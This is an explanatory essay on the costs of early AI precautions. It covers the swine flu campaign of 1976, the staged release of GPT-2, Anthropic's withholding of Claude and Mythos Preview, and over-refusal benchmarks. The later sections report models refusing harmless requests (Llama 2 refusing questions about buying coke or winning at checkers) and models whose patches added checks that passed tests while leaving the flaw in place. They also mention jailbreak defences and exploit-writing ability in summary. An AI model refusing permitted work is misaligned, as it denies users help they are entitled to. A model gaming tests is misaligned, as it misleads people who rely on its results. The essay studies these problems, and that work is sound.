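# When early AI precautions carried real costs, and what that implies

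## What an early precaution is and how its cost can be measured

A precaution is a restriction or preparation that someone adopts before anyone has observed the harm it guards against. Examples include vaccinating a population ahead of an epidemic and adopting a strict building code in a town that has never had an earthquake. In artificial intelligence (AI), precautions come from companies that build AI models and governments that regulate them. A company may hold back a finished model, as OpenAI did for nine months in 2019 with the full version of its text generator GPT-2. It may also train a model to decline certain requests, or run a second program that blocks questions on dangerous subjects. A legislature may forbid a use of AI, or put duties on developers, before any such system has hurt anyone.

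The case for acting so early is that AI systems gain abilities faster than evidence about their risks arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting for proof has a poor record in some fields. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, where calls for more evidence helped industries delay regulation.

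Regulators have debated this choice since the 1970s as the precautionary principle, which has more than twenty definitions. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) describes three, each stricter than the last. Under the weak form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" when serious or irreversible damage threatens. The strong form drops the mention of cost and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strictest form stops the activity until scientists show that the damage will not occur. Sunstein (2003), a legal scholar, objected that the principle, taken at full strength, "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both carry risks. The weak form avoids that objection only because it requires whoever imposes a precaution to count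 the cost.

### False positives and false negatives

A smoke alarm gives a false positive when it sounds because someone has burnt the toast, and a false negative when it stays silent while a mattress smoulders. With AI, a false positive occurs when a company or regulator treats a harmless request, user or model as dangerous, and a false negative occurs when a dangerous one passes as harmless. Kaivanto describes regulators' versions of these errors as a mistaken red light and a mistaken green light.

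Making an alarm more sensitive means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, and only a better detector reduces both. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, used this tradeoff to explain why bodies panic, cough and vomit more often than danger requires. If an animal loses 100 calories by fleeing and would lose 10,000 in a lion attack, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. An animal that flees when the chance is exactly 1 in 100 will flee from nothing 99 times out of 100. So many false alarms don't by themselves count against a precaution, as long as each one causes only a small loss.

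Repeated false alarms can undermine that proviso. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a standards body, reports in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* that American homes without a working smoke alarm had more than twice as many deaths per reported fire in 2012–2016 as homes with one. Yet NFPA's *Home Fire Deaths and Smoke Alarm Fact Sheet* reports that half of the alarms that failed to sound in fires had missing or disconnected batteries, and that nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnection. A false alarm from cooking can therefore lead someone to disconnect an alarm that would have warned them of a later fire. Nesse's calculation treats each alarm as a separate event, so it leaves this effect out.

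### Three different faults

People who call a precaution excessive may mean that it came too early, before the danger existed; that it was too broad, covering harmless cases as well as dangerous ones; or that it was wrongly aimed and would not have stopped the harm, whatever its timing or scope. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) groups two of these complaints together when it warns that pre-emptive measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". A measure is unnecessary if there is no danger to address, but an ineffective one may do nothing about a danger that is real.

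Waiting solves the problem when a measure is too early, but a measure that is too broad needs a narrower rule or a better detector. American regulators found a narrower rule in the late 1970s, after scientists had learned that nitrites in cured meat can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. A ban would have removed the protection that nitrites give against botulism, an often fatal food poisoning. The US Department of Agriculture instead ordered lower doses, combined with an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon was free of measurable levels of the compounds.

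The easiest fault to overlook in a precaution is wrong aim, because a frightening danger seems to justify any response. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Nesse proposed that a defence is worth having only if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A defence that doesn't reduce expected harm is therefore worth nothing, however terrible the danger. Laws can become defences of this kind. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) studies "avoision", conduct in the grey zone between avoiding a law and breaking it, under the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue give firms a reason to obey the letter of the Act, while the expense of obeying gives them a reason to escape as much of its substance as they can. A firm that does both bears much of the cost of the precaution while providing little of the safety.

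In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had cited as needless health or environmental regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had imposed a measure and later science showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the suspected risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both criteria. In about a third of the 88, the risk was real, and in another third the science remained unsettled. The rest included scares that had not led to regulation.

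Hansen and Tickner's count shows that critics' lists of needless regulation are a poor guide to how often regulators have acted against nonexistent dangers. It does not fully support their conclusion that fear of false positives is misplaced. The count treats a rule as a false positive only if the danger did not exist, so a rule against a real danger would be classed as a "real risk" even if it also restricted a great many harmless cases or never worked. The unsettled cases may still turn out either way.

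### What a precaution can cost

The costs are of six kinds, and different people bear them.

- Users go without benefits. A student gets no answer to a harmless chemistry question, or a hospital waits a year for a useful tool. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, add that constraints on AI can cripple its defensive uses, which need many of the same abilities as attacks.
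- Developers do compliance work. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into line with the AI Act, and of up to 17% on top of development costs. Both figures are forecasts, and both are the top of a range.
- Researchers drop projects or never begin them. Nobody can count the inventions that nobody pursued, as Sarma and colleagues point out.
- Large firms gain on small ones. A legal bill of €400,000 hardly registers at a company with billions in revenue and may sink a startup. Rules that hinder the open publication of models have a similar effect, because they leave the technology with a few laboratories.
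- Those who gave the warning lose credibility, and the public may ignore the next one, much as householders disconnect an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason.
- Rules outlive their reason. In 1968 US authorities withdrew permission to sterilise canned bacon by radiation, after studies had found ill effects in animals that ate irradiated food. Hansen and Tickner consider that decision reasonable at the time. Yet the Food and Drug Administration did not begin to approve new uses until the 1980s, and many shoppers never came round.

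Some of these costs are much easier to see than others. A compliance bill is visible, for example, while an abandoned research project is not. Sources disagree about whether the costs of precaution or the costs of failing to act are easier to overlook. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* holds that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and come later. Sarma and colleagues say nearly the reverse: the costs of precaution are diffuse and delayed, so decision-makers underweight them next to vivid harms. Both are right about their own examples. The agency was writing about asbestos and radiation, which injure people slowly, while Sarma and colleagues have in mind sudden failures that everyone would notice.

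Any estimate also has to start from a specific precaution. Kaivanto insists on this, because the cost of a mistaken intervention depends on what the intervention is. We can estimate the cost of a six-month delay or a filter on questions about viruses, but not of "regulating AI" in general. He doubts that even a specific precaution is enough to go on for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots, because they have so many possible uses that nobody can credibly list the benefits a wrong decision would forgo or the harms it would let through.

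The main reason for accepting such costs is the asymmetric-risk argument. Being unprepared for dangerous AI may cause an enormous and permanent loss, while preparing for it too soon or unnecessarily wastes only a little money and time, so it is better to prepare too early than too late. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument but warn that, taken to extremes, it can justify almost any amount of spending. How much spending it supports depends heavily on the estimate of the danger, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the word "hyperanxiety" for a regulator's great overestimate of how likely or severe a catastrophe would be.

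### The problem of hindsight

When no disaster follows a precaution, observers cannot tell from the outside whether the precaution was needless or prevented the disaster. People also tend to undervalue good preparation, because they see that little harm occurred and conclude that the danger was small.

Knowing how a decision turned out also distorts how people judge it. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay staff to tend a bridge over the winter in case of high water. One group decided in advance, and two others judged the city as jurors after an accident. In advance, 24% favoured hiring the staff, while 56.9% said afterwards that the city should have done so, according to Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*. The experiment tested hindsight only after an accident. After a quiet winter, people probably make the opposite error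 and remember the risk as smaller than it looked, but the experiment did not measure that effect.

It is fair to judge a precaution by what the decision-makers knew or could have found out when they chose it. By that standard, a false positive can be a sound decision, and a precaution is miscalibrated only if it was too early, too broad or wrongly aimed given the knowledge of the time. Outcomes still provide some evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically what a result reveals about the earlier odds and the quality of the decision. If experts put a danger at 1%, one year without it is almost no evidence that they were wrong. If the same experts give ten unrelated dangers a 50% chance each and none of them appears, it is reasonable to stop trusting their numbers, because well-calibrated forecasters would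 have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of that result.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions keep these matters apart:

1. What did people know at the time?
2. What did the measure prevent?
3. What did it cost, and whom?
4. Could anyone undo it?

One of Hansen and Tickner's four false positives is the American swine flu campaign of 1976. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, with a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918–1919 pandemic. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion, so the campaign would have broken even with about a 1 in 29 chance of averting a pandemic that costly. The contrary evidence was thin. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers,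 and four developed minor symptoms. Hansen and Tickner find it "not at all obvious" that the decision was wrong.

The swine flu vaccination campaign prevented nothing. We can be sure of this, as we usually can't be in hindsight, because only 40 million of some 200 million Americans were vaccinated, and swine flu did not return that winter among the other 160 million or anywhere else in the world.

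Taxpayers paid about $124 million for the campaign and probably another $100 million for the more than 4,100 lawsuits that followed. Some vaccinated people suffered far more serious harm. By mid-December health officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The rate was one case in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million among unvaccinated people. The country also gained a national disease surveillance system and research into a syndrome that doctors had barely understood.

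The government stopped the programme in December, but it could not undo the 40 million injections already given. In March, one member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, which would have let the government decide later whether to vaccinate. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues reportedly discussed the idea during a break and rejected it, because people would fall ill while the doses were still on their way. There was a precedent in 1957, when the flu arrived early and doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the big outbreaks began.

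## Holding back a finished model: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos in 2026

AI companies have sometimes held back a finished model until they knew more, as one adviser proposed doing with the swine flu vaccine in 1976. They usually do this through staged release, in which a developer publishes weaker versions of a model, or gives small groups of users access, before releasing it in full.

### How staged release works

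A developer who publishes a model in full puts its weights online. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Once other people have copied them, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone with suitable computers can run the model or retrain it for another purpose. Waiting to publish keeps the choice open until someone else publishes an equivalent model.

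Between release stages, the developer can watch what people do with a weaker version and cancel the next stage if the signs are bad. Other people can use the time to prepare defences, such as software that detects machine-written text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, describes the interval as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grow larger.

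Most leading companies now keep their weights private and let customers use their models over the internet. *Staged release*, a forum post on what AI companies should do, says that "staged release" has no precise definition under that arrangement. It can mean starting with a weaker model, with fewer users or with some functions switched off. The post argues that this probably does little when a new model barely improves on those already available. According to the post, the case is stronger when a small advance could enable catastrophic misuse, or when a company is bad at testing its models and blocking misuse. A delay should therefore do most good when a model is far ahead of all others in some dangerous skill and rivals will need a long time to catch up.

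### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that about half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger ones along with the training data and code.

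OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. In its announcement, it introduced these uses with the words "we can also imagine" and cited no test of whether GPT-2's writing deceived anyone. It called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter.

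Researchers disagreed about the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, in the same magazine, argued the opposite. It pointed out that researchers were adapting large language models to other tasks, such as answering questions or judging whether a review is favourable, which made the withheld model a research tool for them.

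In May OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters, reasoning that many groups could already train something similar. It shared the two larger versions with selected outside researchers. It also published a large collection of text generated by all four versions, so that people could practise telling GPT-2's writing from a human's.

OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, along with the first real evidence about the danger. It reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the samples, as a disinformation team would, so the 72% is a result for the model with a human editor.

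OpenAI thought that a usable detector of machine-written text would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but existing methods had accuracies somewhere in the low to mid 90s. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 95 of the 100, but it will also flag 495 of the 9,900 human articles, so about five in six of the articles it flags will have been written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

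By August OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had decided against releasing a large version, and so had a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that had built a similar system called Grover. The chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's largest.

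In November OpenAI released the full model. By then, Cornell researchers had asked readers to rate the credibility of text from different versions. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other developers had released larger language models since August, and OpenAI completed its planned releases mainly to give the field an example of a full staged release.

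### What the nine months cost and prevented

Nobody has measured how much harm the delay did, but it was probably small. Programmers could work with the smaller versions from the start. One built a popular website where anyone could try GPT-2, and a company called DeepTabNine used the model to build a tool that completes lines of code. From August, researchers also had a version whose writing people rated almost as highly as the full model's. Those who needed the full model had to wait nine months or train their own, as several groups did. Some of that duplicated work would have happened anyway.

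The delay probably also prevented very little harm. If GPT-2 had been as useful to propagandists and spammers as OpenAI feared, some of them would probably have used the 774-million-parameter version, whose text readers scored as 97% as credible as the full model's. OpenAI found discussion of such uses but no documented case. This evidence is weak, because it covers less than three months and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, but it suggests that withholding the full model from August to November protected almost nobody.

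The stronger argument for the delay is that people learned from it. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that OpenAI considered the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating because they had helped it anticipate malicious uses. The partners' findings on credibility and propaganda would have been useful to the next developer whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. But OpenAI could have commissioned the same studies while publishing the model, so only some of that knowledge can be credited to the delay.

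In the terms of the previous section, withholding GPT-2 was a precaution that came too early. This was not obvious in advance, since nobody in February 2019 had tested how persuasive the model's text was. OpenAI chose a measure it could reverse at any time, and reversed it once the evidence was available.

### The Claude that Anthropic kept back in 2022

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Jack Clark, had handled the public side of the GPT-2 release as OpenAI's policy director. Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, because it wanted to do more safety testing and feared starting a race between companies to build ever more powerful systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began without Anthropic, which released Claude in March 2023.

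Anthropic bore most of the cost of this decision. It gave up the chance to launch the first widely used chatbot, and OpenAI's product became a household name. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described such sacrifices in general terms, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

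The benefit was a delay of at most a few months before the race began. A single company could not secure a longer delay, because any rival with a comparable model could start the race by releasing it. The extra testing had some value for Claude's eventual users but did not make ChatGPT safer.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but its programming skill also made it very good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let an attacker crash a program or take it over. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

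Some of these flaws were very old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. The maintainers had already fixed both flaws, so Anthropic could publish the details and outsiders could check them.

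Mythos Preview could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* gives Anthropic's comparison with its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse), Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took full control of one.

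This ability is dual-use because defenders and attackers both begin by looking for the same flaws. Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave the model to defenders first. The eleven outside partners at launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. In June it admitted about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

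Everyone else went without the model, including smaller software firms, independent security researchers, and customers with no interest in hacking, though people who maintain open-source programs could apply for access. On the problems of the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Anthropic was withholding a model that was much better at mathematics and programming because of one dangerous skill, so the precaution was broad even if the danger was real.

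Some experts doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His main objection was that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Simon Willison, a software developer whose commentary on AI is widely read, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but he expected the caution to prove justified in this case, according to The Decoder.

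### What the record of repairs shows

A flaw does less harm once someone has fixed it, so the number of flaws fixed is a better measure of Project Glasswing than the number found. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source software it scans. It reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after each program. The figures below are as of 2 November 2026.

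| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The best-known criticism, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), uses a lower number, 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings (about 0.6%), and calls the result "a staggering failure". The firm's researcher Patrick Garrity also found that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September.

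Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference between the two sets of figures to how a fix is defined. The 217 are entries labeled "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic's report. By the broader measure, repairs had not stalled. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had himself noted a figure of 421 in September, so maintainers patched about 200 more flaws in the following two months.

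The patch rate should also be calculated from the 5,087 candidates that Anthropic had reported, rather than all 37,966, because maintainers cannot repair a flaw that nobody has told them about. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the full set. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported candidates, which is much higher than VulnCheck's 0.6% but still leaves thousands of reports with no known repair.

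Critics also wanted to know the false positive rate, the share of supposed flaws that turn out not to be flaws. Anthropic's figures put it at about 6% among the candidates that outside firms reviewed. Anthropic also sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. But Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

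Both figures can be right. Anthropic now sends many reports without outside review, at the request of maintainers who want everything, and it warns that these may contain false positives. In its 6% figure, Anthropic also counts a flaw as valid even when someone else has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Among the flaws that had severity ratings from both Claude and maintainers in September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

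The project has thus moved some of the checking onto people who did not choose the precaution. In October 2026, Anthropic described itself in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". AI has not yet removed that bottleneck. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under a range of conditions. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place.

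The public count leaves out a large part of the benefit, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair flaws in their own products without reporting them to Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic said in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. It also reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic has an interest in the project's success, and nobody outside can add up the private repairs, but the true total is almost certainly well above 629.

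The number of attacks the project prevented is harder to determine. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also have used few of the flaws if maintainers had repaired them before attackers learned of them, which was the project's purpose.

### A pause on new releases

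On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed a further precaution. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", meaning its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. These classifiers are separate AI systems that flag dangerous requests or answers, and Anthropic had found that they fell short of the standard that more capable models require. The pause had already delayed some launches. It is separate from the delay in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay.

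This precaution has a clearer end point than the withholding of GPT-2, because it ends when the classifiers are good enough. Outsiders cannot yet tell when that will be, since the statement Johnson quotes gives neither the standard nor how far the classifiers fall short of it. The immediate commercial cost seems to have been slight. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. However, investors were reacting to the whole essay, and one morning's share price is weak evidence of the sales Anthropic may lose to competitors while it waits.

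### How the cases compare

The three decisions rested on very different evidence. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 months before it learned how persuasive the model was. When Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, its main worry was how other companies would respond, which testing Claude could not have settled. Before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic had working exploits and an earlier model to compare them against. The case for restricting Mythos Preview was therefore the best supported of the three, even if Schneier is right that other models were nearly as good.

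The length of each delay had little to do with how long the defences needed. OpenAI waited nine months, and by then its own detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which was still less than OpenAI thought a detector needed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first public model of the Mythos class, on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that the company had gained confidence in its filters, which pass risky requests to a weaker model. Repairs to open-source software had barely begun. By Anthropic's count on 22 May, archived by the security mailing list Openwall (2026), maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. Since June, the main protection has come from the filters and from trusted access, under which Anthropic gives vetted security professionals abilities that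 it denies the general public.

GPT-2 was much easier to copy than Mythos. The engineer Chip Huyen said in 2019 that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2 because the work was "very easily replicable", though she thought it might set a useful precedent. Only a few companies could train a model like Mythos Preview. But attackers don't need that particular model if another one will lead them to the same flaw. VulnCheck reports that the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. By September Garrity had counted 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before hearing from Anthropic. Language models were also improving fast. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, the best score rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

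Withholding Mythos Preview could therefore protect people only until other models caught up, and its value depended on how many flaws defenders could fix in the meantime. In April Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for running the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. By May it said that progress was no longer limited by finding flaws but by checking and patching them. More money for maintainers at the outset would probably have led to more fixes in the same nine weeks.

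## Models trained to refuse too much

A company that releases a model can still restrict it, most simply by training it to decline certain requests. Without such training, a language model will follow malicious instructions as readily as any others. But the training often makes models decline harmless requests too, which researchers call over-refusal. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 could refuse a question about where to buy a can of coke as a "harmful and illegal request", apparently because "coke" can also mean cocaine. A precaution that causes over-refusal is too broad, even when the danger behind it is real.

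### How the habit forms

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of examples that show how it should behave. Each safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, often a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that". The developer wants the model to learn not to help people do harm, but harmful requests use many of the same words, so a model can get most of the examples right just by learning which words tend to come before a refusal. It may then refuse harmless requests that contain those words, such as a question about how to kill weeds. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this "lexical overfitting" in *XSTest*.

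Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, produced the effect on purpose. They fine-tuned five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 256 harmful requests, which contained the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". In each copy's training data, answers to requests with one of these words opened with a stock refusal, while the other answers only explained what was wrong with the request. The copy trained on stock refusals for "shoot" answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, compared with 88% for a copy trained without stock refusals. For "drug", "kill" and "steal", the drops were between 6 and 12 percentage points. The result for "money" is less clear, because all five copies answered fewer of those questions, including the four whose stock refusals were for other words.

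### What happens when developers test only for harm

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up of harmful requests. A developer who relies on this test sees an improvement whenever the model becomes more cautious, but doesn't see the harmless requests it has started to refuse. Over several rounds of training, the model will gradually refuse more.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from eight families and found that those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The paper also tested several defences against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Earlier researchers had judged these defences by the attacks they stopped, but most of the defences also made the models refuse more harmless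 requests.

The trade-off between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones varied widely between models. When Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be safe as well as helpful, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more toxic prompts and around 55% more harmless ones. With the same instruction, Mistral Large refused around 20% more toxic prompts and only around 10% more harmless ones. If over-refusal were simply an unavoidable result of making models safer, we would expect the trade-offs to be more similar.

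### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest was the first test suite made to measure over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about history. Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by changing a few words of the safe ones, so that "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) became "kill a person". With both sets, a model can't do well on the whole test by answering everything.

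Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It refused, at least in part, all 25 prompts that put violent words in an obviously safe setting, such as how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty. Much of this came from its system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before a user's message. After criticism from Röttger and colleagues and others, Meta's researchers removed the prompt, and full refusals fell to 14%, but the model still wouldn't help users beat their partner at checkers. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts while refusing all but one of the unsafe ones.

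XSTest soon became too easy for newer models, and Cui and colleagues designed OR-Bench to be harder and much larger. They had one model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless lookalikes, then had three other models vote on whether each result was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, from which they picked about 1,000 hard ones that at least three leading models had refused.

Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard prompts. Anthropic had said that its Claude 3 models refused less, but they still refused between 91.0% and 96.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%. The refusal rate of Meta's models fell faster, from 96.0% for Llama 2 70B to 37.7% for Llama 3 70B and 3.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. Google's rose from 9.7% for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

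These numbers exaggerate what users experienced, since the hard set consists of prompts that models had already refused. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set of 80,000 prompts, but even that set was written to provoke refusals. Some of the refusals were also correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 2% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful, and the share is probably higher in the hard set, because models are more likely to refuse a harmful prompt than a safe one.

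### Rates in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, Jordan gave the public test sets to six commercial models (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). He counted an answer as a refusal only if two models from other companies both judged it to be one. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts, while StrongREJECT and HarmBench contain harmful ones.

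| Model | XSTest (safe) | OR-Bench hard set (safe) | FalseReject (safe) | StrongREJECT (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 | 59.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 | 91.6 |
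| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 82.2 |

The crude mistakes of 2023 have almost disappeared, and each of the six models refused less than 3% of XSTest. The models still make many mistakes on prompts written to look dangerous. The figures for Opus 5 leave out requests that a separate safety classifier stopped, including another 16.3% of StrongREJECT and 34.6% of HarmBench. The full product therefore let through far fewer harmful requests than the table suggests.

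Anthropic's own tests with harmless requests found much lower refusal rates. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of these requests and Opus 4 refused 0.05%, a difference within the margin of error. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives a rate of 0.23% for the later Opus 4.5. Most of that model's refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity or human trafficking.

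Avoiding needless refusals is harder in longer conversations. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, found that DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9% of single harmless requests. They then set up 30 scenarios, such as a game or a translation job, and made 20 requests in each that were harmless in that setting. DeepSeek-R1 did best of the four models tested, but its average compliance was only a little over 60%. Many of these requests would be dangerous outside the scenario, so the model had to keep track of the setting to answer correctly.

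### Training on reasons instead of refusals

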